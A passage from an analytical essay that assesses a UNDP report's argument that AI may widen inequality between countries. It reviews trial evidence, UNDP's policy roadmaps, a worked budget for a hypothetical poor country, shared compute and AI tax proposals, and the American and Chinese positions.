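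Evidence for personal farming advice is weaker. In several African countries, farmers who used an app called Virtual Agronomist harvested 1.4 to 1.9 times as much as neighbours who didn't. But the farmers chose whether to use it, and those who did may have been more skilled or had more money for fertiliser, as the World Bank acknowledges.

### UNDP's own examples

UNDP offers several success stories from Asia. Most of its figures describe how much people use a service, and in some cases AI plays only a small part.

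| Example | Reported result | What it measures | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit scoring, Mongolia | Over $70 million lent to nearly 4,000 businesses | Amount of lending | Central |
| Flood forecasts, northeast India | Twice the accuracy and longer warnings | Quality of forecasts | Central |
| Farm tools, Viet Nam | About 39 million farmers reached | Reach | Unclear |
| Traffy Fondue, Bangkok | Nearly 600,000 reports from residents | Use | Probably minor |
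| Moments of Life, Singapore | Paperwork cut from about 120 minutes to 15 | Time saved | Little or none |

The Mongolian loans average about $17,500 per business. Some borrowers might have got a loan without AI, and others may struggle to repay. To measure the effect of the loans, researchers could compare businesses whose credit scores fell just above the lender's cut-off with those just below it. The two groups would be nearly identical except for the loans, so later differences in profits would mostly be due to the lending.

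The flood forecasts are better evidence. The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without a starting point, since doubling could mean going from 10% to 20% or from 40% to 80%, and it doesn't show how many false alarms there were. But the World Bank describes a similar advance with Google's Flood Hub, an AI system that can predict extreme floods without long records from river gauges. Eighty countries, many of them developing, now have free forecasts comparable to those in Europe. European countries already had good forecasts, so poorer countries have caught up in this case. Whether the forecasts save lives and property still depends on the warnings reaching people who have somewhere safe to go.

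The Vietnamese figure of 39 million probably includes family members or registered accounts, since only about 14 million people in Viet Nam work in farming, forestry and fishing. Schellekens and his colleagues describe the tools as "digital" and say they provide real-time data and let buyers trace produce, both of which a database can do without AI.

Bangkok's Traffy Fondue lets residents report things like broken pavements, and passes the reports to the responsible agency. AI can help sort them, but the main innovation is giving residents a convenient way to report problems. How quickly the city fixes the problems would be a better measure than the number of reports, which could rise because residents trust the city to respond or because the streets are getting worse.

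Singapore's Moments of Life has a measured benefit, but it began in 2018, well before ChatGPT, and saves time mainly by combining several agencies' forms. It is a good digital service in one of the world's richest countries. If anything, it suggests that a capable government can widen the gap between countries even with ordinary software.

The World Bank also gives some weak examples. Singapore's tax chatbot saved taxpayers 11,666 hours in 2024, about as much time as six people work in a year. In Kenya, an algorithm assigns more than 10,000 court cases a year to mediators. It usually takes a day or less, while finding a mediator used to take up to ten days. But the World Bank's figure of up to 8% more cases resolved is a projection.

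### From successful trials to national incomes

A tool that works in a trial may work less well across a country. In one group of clinics, a Google system for detecting diabetic eye disease rejected more than a fifth of the photos that nurses took, because the lighting was worse than in the images it was trained on. Uploads that took seconds in the laboratory took over a minute, and one clinic lost its internet connection for two hours in one day. Even if the clinics fixed these problems, they would soon have more patients to refer than eye surgeons could treat. The World Bank calls this a moving bottleneck. It also warns that the tutoring trials published so far may overstate average effects, because they are few and mostly pilots.

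Some gains would also shrink if everyone had the tool. A Kenyan shop with better marketing may get some of its extra sales by taking customers from the shop next door. If AI helps every farmer in a region grow more maize, the price may fall, which would help families who buy maize but reduce the farmers' gains. A trial that gives the tool to only a few people usually misses these effects.

A programme could keep its full effect nationwide and the country might still not catch up, because a richer country could gain more over the same period. Trials can't show whether this happened, since they compare people with and without AI in the same country. To test the catching-up argument directly, researchers would have to run the same trial in rich and poor countries and then track incomes in both.

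Poorer countries may find it easier to catch up in health and schooling than in income. Nearly all children in rich countries already learn to read, so a good AI reading tutor has much less to add there. Income has no such ceiling, and rich countries can keep finding profitable uses for AI. Poorer countries could therefore narrow the gap in human development, which UNDP cares about most, while falling further behind in GDP. Better schooling should eventually raise incomes too, but a ten-year-old who learns to read this year won't start work until the mid-2030s.

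## What governments are advised to do and what they are doing

UNDP expects AI to widen inequality between countries unless governments act, so its case depends partly on whether its policy advice would work. Schellekens's launch slides present this advice as seven principles, a plan with deadlines, and separate roadmaps for countries of different capacity. Most of the advice is sensible, but it reads more like a list of everything a country needs than a guide for a finance minister with a small budget.

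### Principles, levers and deadlines

The seven principles fall into three groups. The examples in the last column are illustrations, not UNDP's own.

| Group | Principles | What following them might involve |
|---|---|---|
| Put people first | Human development as a lens; equity by design; participation and collective voice | Judging an AI tutor by what pupils learn, and trying it with rural pupils before a national launch |
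| Govern innovation responsibly | Proportionality and risk assessment; transparency and accountability | Checking a welfare algorithm more strictly than a chatbot that gives library opening hours |
| Build future-ready systems | Sustainability and resilience; competition and open ecosystems | Securing a power supply before approving a data centre, and refusing contracts that tie a ministry to one supplier |

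UNDP advises governments to first identify their "binding constraints", the shortages that stop other improvements from helping. They can then work on hard levers (power, internet access, devices, compute and secure data storage) and soft levers (skills, institutions and safeguards). UNDP recommends regional cooperation on the hard levers and learning from other countries on the soft ones. This makes sense because neighbours can share a data centre, but each country has to train its own teachers and judges.

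| Period | Aim | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|
| First year | Quick wins and foundations | Electricity, internet and devices; a task force on inclusion; basic AI literacy; new rules for buying AI and handling data |
| Years one to two | Larger programmes | Compute, local data centres and energy; bodies to govern data; inclusion targets in national plans |
| Years three to five | Lasting policy | Better measures of inclusion; enforcement of revised rules; wider use of successful pilots; secure funding |

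The first-year list mixes tasks that take very different amounts of time. A ministry can rewrite its purchasing rules in a few months, but extending a power grid takes years. The order is also odd, since long-term funding for building capability comes last, after investment in compute and data centres.

The advice on measurement is better. UNDP wants governments to pilot an "exclusion dashboard", a set of figures on whom AI services fail to reach. It also suggests measures for each sector, such as waiting times in health care, complaint rates in finance, and how often courts overturn decisions. These measures are more useful than the counts of users and loans in UNDP's own success stories. UNDP also says people should be able to appeal decisions that AI has influenced, which CADE highlights in its summary.

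The roadmaps divide countries into three tiers:

| Capacity | Objective | Main priorities |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Basic, affordable access | Power, connections, devices, cheap payments and digital ID; AI that works offline for front-line staff; a simple way to complain |
| Transitional | Inclusive use nationwide | Turning pilots into national systems; common standards for data and purchasing; more local talent |
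| Higher | Governance, competition and public goods | Stronger safeguards; regional rules; sharing tools that other countries can adopt |

Schellekens's slides include no score or threshold for assigning a country to a tier, and some countries belong in more than one. India, for example, has a large software industry and many villages that still need basic access.

### One country's choices

A hypothetical lower-capacity country has 10 million people and $60 million to spend on AI over five years, or $1.20 per person per year. Half of its 2 million households have no electricity. If each connection costs $600, connecting them all would cost $600 million, ten times the budget. The government can't afford the first item on UNDP's list, so it decides to equip public services instead.

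The country has 1,200 clinics and 3,000 schools without reliable power or internet. Suppose solar panels and a connection cost $15,000 per site over five years. Equipping every site would cost $63 million and leave nothing for training, so the government might settle on this budget:

| Spending over five years | Cost |
|---|---|
| Power and internet for all 1,200 clinics | $18 million |
| Power and internet for 1,000 of the 3,000 schools | $15 million |
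| Maths tutoring by text message for 300,000 pupils, at $5 each for four years | $6 million |
| Training for 20,000 teachers and health workers, at $300 each | $6 million |
| Digital payments, a complaints office and data rules | $8 million |
| Trials and surveys | $3 million |
| Reserve for repairs and price rises | $4 million |

The $5 is the running cost of Rori, the Ghanaian tutor, and the other prices are assumptions. Two-thirds of the schools get no power or internet. If the government picks schools near main roads, it can equip them more cheaply but widens the gap between town and country. Picking remote schools will probably reach fewer pupils for the same money.

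The clinics could use an offline model or an online service. An offline model keeps working when the connection fails, and no foreign company can switch it off, but someone has to update it. An online service improves without local effort, but the clinics lose access whenever the network goes down.

Digital ID would make it cheaper to pay people, but those without an ID could lose their benefits, a danger UNDP warns about elsewhere. To avoid this, the government would have to keep accepting paper documents and pay for two systems. UNDP also wants people to supervise AI in front-line services. That works only if they can tell good advice from bad, which the health workers in the Nigerian study often couldn't.

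The budget contains nothing for compute, which is probably right at this stage. Even if a donor offered a free data centre, the government would still need electricity and staff to run it.

### Skills before devices

In their Brookings article, Schellekens and his colleagues warn governments not to repeat the mistake of One Laptop per Child, a non-profit project that designed cheap laptops for schoolchildren in poor countries. They argue that many laptops went unused or misused because schools lacked trained teachers, good local material and reliable connections. They conclude that human capital must be the priority.

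They cite no trial, but Julian Cristia and colleagues ran a randomised evaluation of the laptops in more than 300 rural primary schools in Peru. The country bought around 850,000 of them, and the programme raised the number of computers per pupil from 0.12 to 1.18. After about 15 months, pupils in schools with laptops did no better in maths or language than those in the comparison schools. There were some inconclusive signs of better general reasoning.

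Santiago Cueto and colleagues later followed 531 schools, using ten years of administrative records. They found no significant improvement in schools' academic results, and some evidence that pupils moved through the grades more slowly. The laptops also had no significant effect on how many pupils finished school or went to university. Pupils became better at using computers, but their cognitive skills didn't improve.

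This is strong evidence against simply handing out devices. It is weaker evidence for UNDP's remedy, because the trial compared laptops with no laptops and didn't test laptops combined with well-trained teachers. Teachers in the programme got some training, but their digital skills didn't improve and they made little use of the computers in class. A government that delivers tablets along with a short course for teachers could easily get the same result.

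Another possible explanation is that schools set aside regular sessions for Rori, while the Peruvian laptops came with many programs but no such routine. The most important factor may be whether someone has decided exactly what pupils will do with a device, rather than whether skills or devices come first.

UNDP isn't consistent about what countries should do first. The article puts human capital first, while the roadmap for lower-capacity countries starts with connectivity, power and devices. At the Bangkok launch, Muthukrishna advised countries to build basic infrastructure and then consider the "soft elements", according to UNDP, though he also wanted to put people before technology.

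A government could settle the order by finding out where it loses most people. Suppose 90% of people have electricity, 60% of those have internet access, 70% of those have a suitable device, and 30% of those can use AI well:

0.9 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 11%

Raising the last figure to 40% would bring the total to 15%, while bringing electricity to everyone would raise it only to 13%, probably at a much higher cost. Expanding access to electricity would matter much more in a country where only 20% of people have it. Voice assistants may also reduce the skill people need to ask a question, but people would still need as much skill to judge the answer.

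### Sharing compute and language models

UNDP also wants countries to treat compute, data and large AI models as regional public goods. Schellekens and his colleagues suggest that ASEAN countries share a cloud for AI research, and that South Asian countries work together to build models in local languages. They expect sharing to cut costs and give countries more bargaining power with big technology companies.

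Whether owning AI chips is cheaper than renting them depends on how much they are used. Suppose a server with eight chips costs $400,000 to buy and run for four years. Each chip then costs about $1.43 per hour of use if the server runs all the time, but $5.71 if it is idle three-quarters of the time. If renting a chip costs $2.50 an hour, owning is cheaper only if the server is in use at least 57% of the time. A small country may never reach that level alone, but several countries sharing a server might.

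Europe has shown that such sharing can work. Ten countries and the EU funded LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland with a budget of about €200 million. The EU paid half and allocates half the computing time to researchers across Europe. The ten countries divide the rest according to what they paid. Researchers have used LUMI to train Finnish language models and an early version of Olmo, the American open model. But these countries already had good research networks and reliable power, and had long funded projects together. ASEAN or South Asian governments would first have to agree on who hosts the machine and who gets priority when it is full. Dividing computing time by contribution, as LUMI's member countries do, would also give the poorest members the least.

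Language models are easier to share because copying one costs almost nothing. In 2023 Singapore committed S$70 million (about $52 million) to a programme that develops SEA-LION, a family of open models for Southeast Asian languages. The Indonesian company GoTo used SEA-LION to build its own model, Sahabat-AI. Latam-GPT, the Latin American model, reportedly had an initial budget of about $550,000.

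Both projects came to rely on models from larger companies. The SEA-LION team trained its first versions from scratch but later adapted models from Meta, Google and Alibaba. This saves a lot of money, but the region still depends on foreign companies to keep publishing new models. Singapore pays for SEA-LION, so it is not the kind of pooled project UNDP proposes. It does fit UNDP's advice that higher-capacity countries build things their neighbours can adopt, which may be more realistic than pooling.

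It is too early to know what either project has done for incomes. A model can score well on a Khmer or Quechua test without anyone using it in a clinic. General models are also improving in many languages, so a regional team could spend two years building a model and then see a free general model outperform it. The recordings and texts the team collects would stay useful longer, because developers can use them to train and test any later model.

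### Who pays

Schellekens mentions "sustainable financing" several times on his slides but does not say how much is needed or who would provide it. The countries that most need to spend have the least money, and several rich countries, above all the United States, have cut their foreign aid.

At an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund on AI with a target of $3 billion. That is about 1% of what private investors put into American AI companies in 2025, and less than 50 cents for each of the nearly 7 billion people in developing countries. The fund could pay for useful trials, training and open datasets, but not for power grids.

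A tax on AI use could raise more money. The token tax that Irwin and colleagues propose would apply only to final consumers, not to businesses that use AI to make other products, and would exempt AI companies with low revenue.

The tax's main weakness for poor countries is that it would raise very little there. If 330,000 people in the imaginary country above used AI and one in ten of them paid $100 a year for it, a 10% tax would raise $330,000 a year, less than 3% of the government's small AI budget. Most of the revenue worldwide would go to rich countries, because people there spend the most on AI. The tax would keep some revenue from going abroad, but it wouldn't move much income from rich countries to poor ones.

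Irwin and colleagues also discuss several practical objections:

- AI companies may pass the tax on to customers, and those who can barely afford AI would be the first to give it up.
- The same sentence takes more tokens in some languages than in others, so some speakers could pay more tax for the same service. Irwin and colleagues suggest setting different rates by language.
- Companies could under-report tokens. The simpler ways of checking don't work reliably yet, so auditors would currently need inside access to the models.
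- Firms could avoid the tax by running open models on their own machines.
- The United States could retaliate, as it threatened to do with tariffs when European countries taxed digital services.

They answer the last objection by proposing that groups of countries introduce the tax together. That might work for the EU, which has a large market. A group of low-income countries would have much less bargaining power, since AI companies earn little from them and could leave.

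How governments share the revenue among countries matters more than what they tax. Low-income countries have roughly 8% of the world's people but account for perhaps 1% of AI use. If a worldwide tax raised $10 billion, they would get about $100 million if the revenue stayed where people use AI, and about $800 million if it were divided by population. Their governments could spend the money on schools or give it to households as cash. But rich countries would have to agree to give up the $700 million difference.

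Nobody has found a reliable way to make them agree. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a "windfall clause", under which AI companies promise to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. Signing costs companies little while such profits are unlikely, but they may try to get out of the promise if the profits arrive. UN members are negotiating a tax convention that would include rules for services sold across borders, and aim to finish in 2027. The United States, where most of the big AI companies are based, withdrew from the talks in February 2025.

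In the rest of its advice, UNDP asks higher-capacity countries to promote competition and share what they build, and urges companies to help, but again it proposes nothing that would oblige either to do so. In the meantime, poorer countries can protect themselves through contracts. A ministry could insist on the right to export its data and test the system for bias, and on a year's notice before the supplier withdraws the system. Several ministries buying together would be more likely to get such terms.

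### The American version of the argument

In January 2026 the White House's Council of Economic Advisers used the same historical comparison as UNDP to argue for American dominance in AI. Its economists cite Pomeranz's book, describe the past 25 years as a period of convergence, and ask whether AI will bring a second Great Divergence. They don't answer directly, but they expect AI to raise GDP in countries that embrace it, and they explain how the Trump administration intends to keep the United States ahead.

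| | UNDP | Council of Economic Advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Stop poorer countries from falling behind | Keep the United States ahead |
| Main evidence | Internet access, skills, preparedness, exposed workers | Investment, model performance, company revenue, adoption |
| Main policies | Connections, training, safeguards, shared compute | Tax breaks, faster permits, more energy, fewer rules, technology exports |
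| Concentration of AI | A danger to reduce | A lead to defend |

The Council of Economic Advisers and UNDP agree on many of the facts. The Council attributes low AI use in poor countries to a lack of much the same things as UNDP does, including electricity, internet access and digital skills. It ranks the United States first on most measures, China second and the EU third. For instance, the United States had built 154 of the world's 331 large AI systems by 2024.

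The council's economists explain that the highest of Alonso and colleagues' estimates for American GDP applies if AI mainly replaces unskilled workers, which is also the case in which rich and poor countries diverge. The United States would therefore gain most from the outcome UNDP most wants to prevent, which shows how far their aims differ. The economists mention this condition in a parenthesis and don't discuss what it would mean for the poorer countries.

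Some of their evidence is weak. They report that members of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on AI supply chains, grew by 2.5% a year on average between late 2022 and late 2025, compared with 1.1% for the G7. But the partnership began only in December 2025, so it can't have caused that growth. Japan also belongs to both groups.

American policies are more concrete than UNDP's recommendations. Congress has let companies deduct the full cost of data centre equipment from their taxable profits at once. President Trump has ordered faster permits for data centres, and the energy department has identified 16 federal sites for them. Trump has also tried to limit state rules on AI. The Council of Economic Advisers, part of the administration promoting deregulation, estimates that deregulation across the whole economy could add 0.3 to 0.8 percentage points to annual growth for two decades.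 If that is right, deregulation would widen the gap with poor countries more than AI does in the IMF's high scenario, where the American advantage is about 0.26 points a year.

Developing countries appear mainly in a short passage on leapfrogging, which suggests that people there may use AI mostly on smartphones. American technology exports could help them do so. A Kenyan company that gets a good model cheaply benefits whatever the seller's motive. However, a government that exports AI to stay dominant has little reason to help its customers switch to another supplier or build competing products.

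### China as a partner

UNDP has treated China as an ally on this subject. Its representative in China presented the report in Beijing in January 2026 and called for more cooperation, shared infrastructure and regulation to make AI a public good (Trankmann, 2026, *Remarks by Ms Beate Trankmann at the Policy Dialogue on AI*). She put China "at the forefront of this" because of its large share of AI patents. Patents are poor evidence of that, since a patent lets its owner stop others from using an invention. China's open models would have been a better example.

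In July UNDP's head, Alexander De Croo, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai. According to UNDP (2026), he met China's science minister to discuss cooperation among developing countries, and argued that every country needs the capacity to govern AI. He also spoke at forums organised by Tsinghua University and the University of Science and Technology of China, which had both contributed background papers to the report. UNDP clearly wants China to be involved in governing AI internationally. But Trankmann didn't ask China to take on a specific role, and UNDP's account of the visit doesn't record De Croo asking either.

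At the Shanghai conference, China launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organisation, which is meant to promote shared technology and common standards. Xi Jinping warned at the conference that unequal access to digital infrastructure could create "new historical injustices", according to Communicate Online's *Two AI futures emerge as China champions open models*. China also plans to train thousands of people from developing countries. Semafor reports that in Geneva earlier that month, Chinese officials had presented open models as a development tool for lower-income countries, in implicit contrast to expensive and restricted American models.

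Critics say China is acting out of self-interest. The Strategist's *Keep an eye on China’s AI governance offensive* argues that China mainly wants to catch up technically and export illiberal values. Carnegie Endowment (2026) says China is filling the gap the United States left by withdrawing from talks on AI norms, and is seeking developing countries' support for state control of technology. Shinan Hao, a scholar in Shanghai, says in Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence* that the plan could extend the model of the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building ports, railways and telecoms networks abroad.

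These concerns are reasonable, but the offer still has value. A country can keep using an open Chinese model if relations worsen, though it has less freedom if a Chinese company also builds and operates the data centre. The same applies to American suppliers. A country that can credibly buy from either side should get better terms from both, and rivalry between China and the US could do more to lower prices for poor countries than UNDP's appeals for sharing.

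### What has followed the report

Many governments and international bodies worked on AI and inequality in 2026, so a policy that resembles UNDP's advice may not have come from it. Good evidence of the report's influence would be a government programme that started after December 2025 and either cited the report or adopted one of its distinctive ideas, such as an exclusion dashboard.

The clearest effects are within UNDP. Before the launch, it described the report as a challenge to its staff to put AI at the core of their policy and programme work. In Beijing, Trankmann drew on the advice to ask policymakers to close the gender gap in smartphone ownership, require bias tests for AI used in lending and hiring, and adapt social protection for office workers whose jobs AI threatens. The last request is the most useful addition because it directly addresses the vulnerability gap.

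The report has had press coverage but little critical discussion. In the Philippines, Daily Tribune's *UNDP* (2026) covered a release there on 18 March, mostly in the words of UNDP's web summary. It repeated the claim, probably mistaken, that 75% of firms expect job losses. At the Bangkok launch, Urvashi Aneja praised the report for cutting through the hype, but she founded the Digital Futures Lab, which wrote part of the background research. A Thai official at the same event described his country's system for governing AI, which the government began expanding after ChatGPT's release, well before UNDP's report.

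The biggest international initiatives also originated before UNDP's report. China proposed its cooperation organisation in July 2025, and a UN advisory body recommended a global fund for AI in 2024. In October 2026 another UN report warned that AI, renewable energy and ageing populations could deepen inequality, according to Global Issues' *AI, green energy and economic transitions risk leaving vulnerable communities behind* (2026). That report covers a much wider subject than UNDP's. A paper from the World Internet Conference, a Chinese-led organisation, discusses unequal readiness, compute and labour markets under headings close to UNDP's, but anyone writing about the AI divide would probably cover those topics.

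The most authoritative new source is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which published its preliminary report in July. The UN General Assembly set up the panel in 2025 with 40 experts from all regions. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa chair it. Like UNDP, the panel thinks the divide goes beyond access to AI. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, it also includes countries' ability to build computing infrastructure, train specialists, regulate AI and influence international rules. The panel found that two countries hold about 90% of the compute behind the leading AI systems, according to The Next Web's *UN’s first global AI science panel* (2026).

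The panel's evidence supports UNDP's description of the capability gap, but not necessarily its forecast. Some of that evidence is also not new. The panel reports that 118 countries, mostly in the Global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI, but the UN's advisory body had already published that number in 2024. Two UN reports that draw on the same older figures are not independent findings.

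The panel's role is "scientific rather than regulatory" (UN News, 2026). It presented its findings to governments at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, but it can't require them to do anything. It also found that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, so most don't yet have one that could include UNDP's advice.
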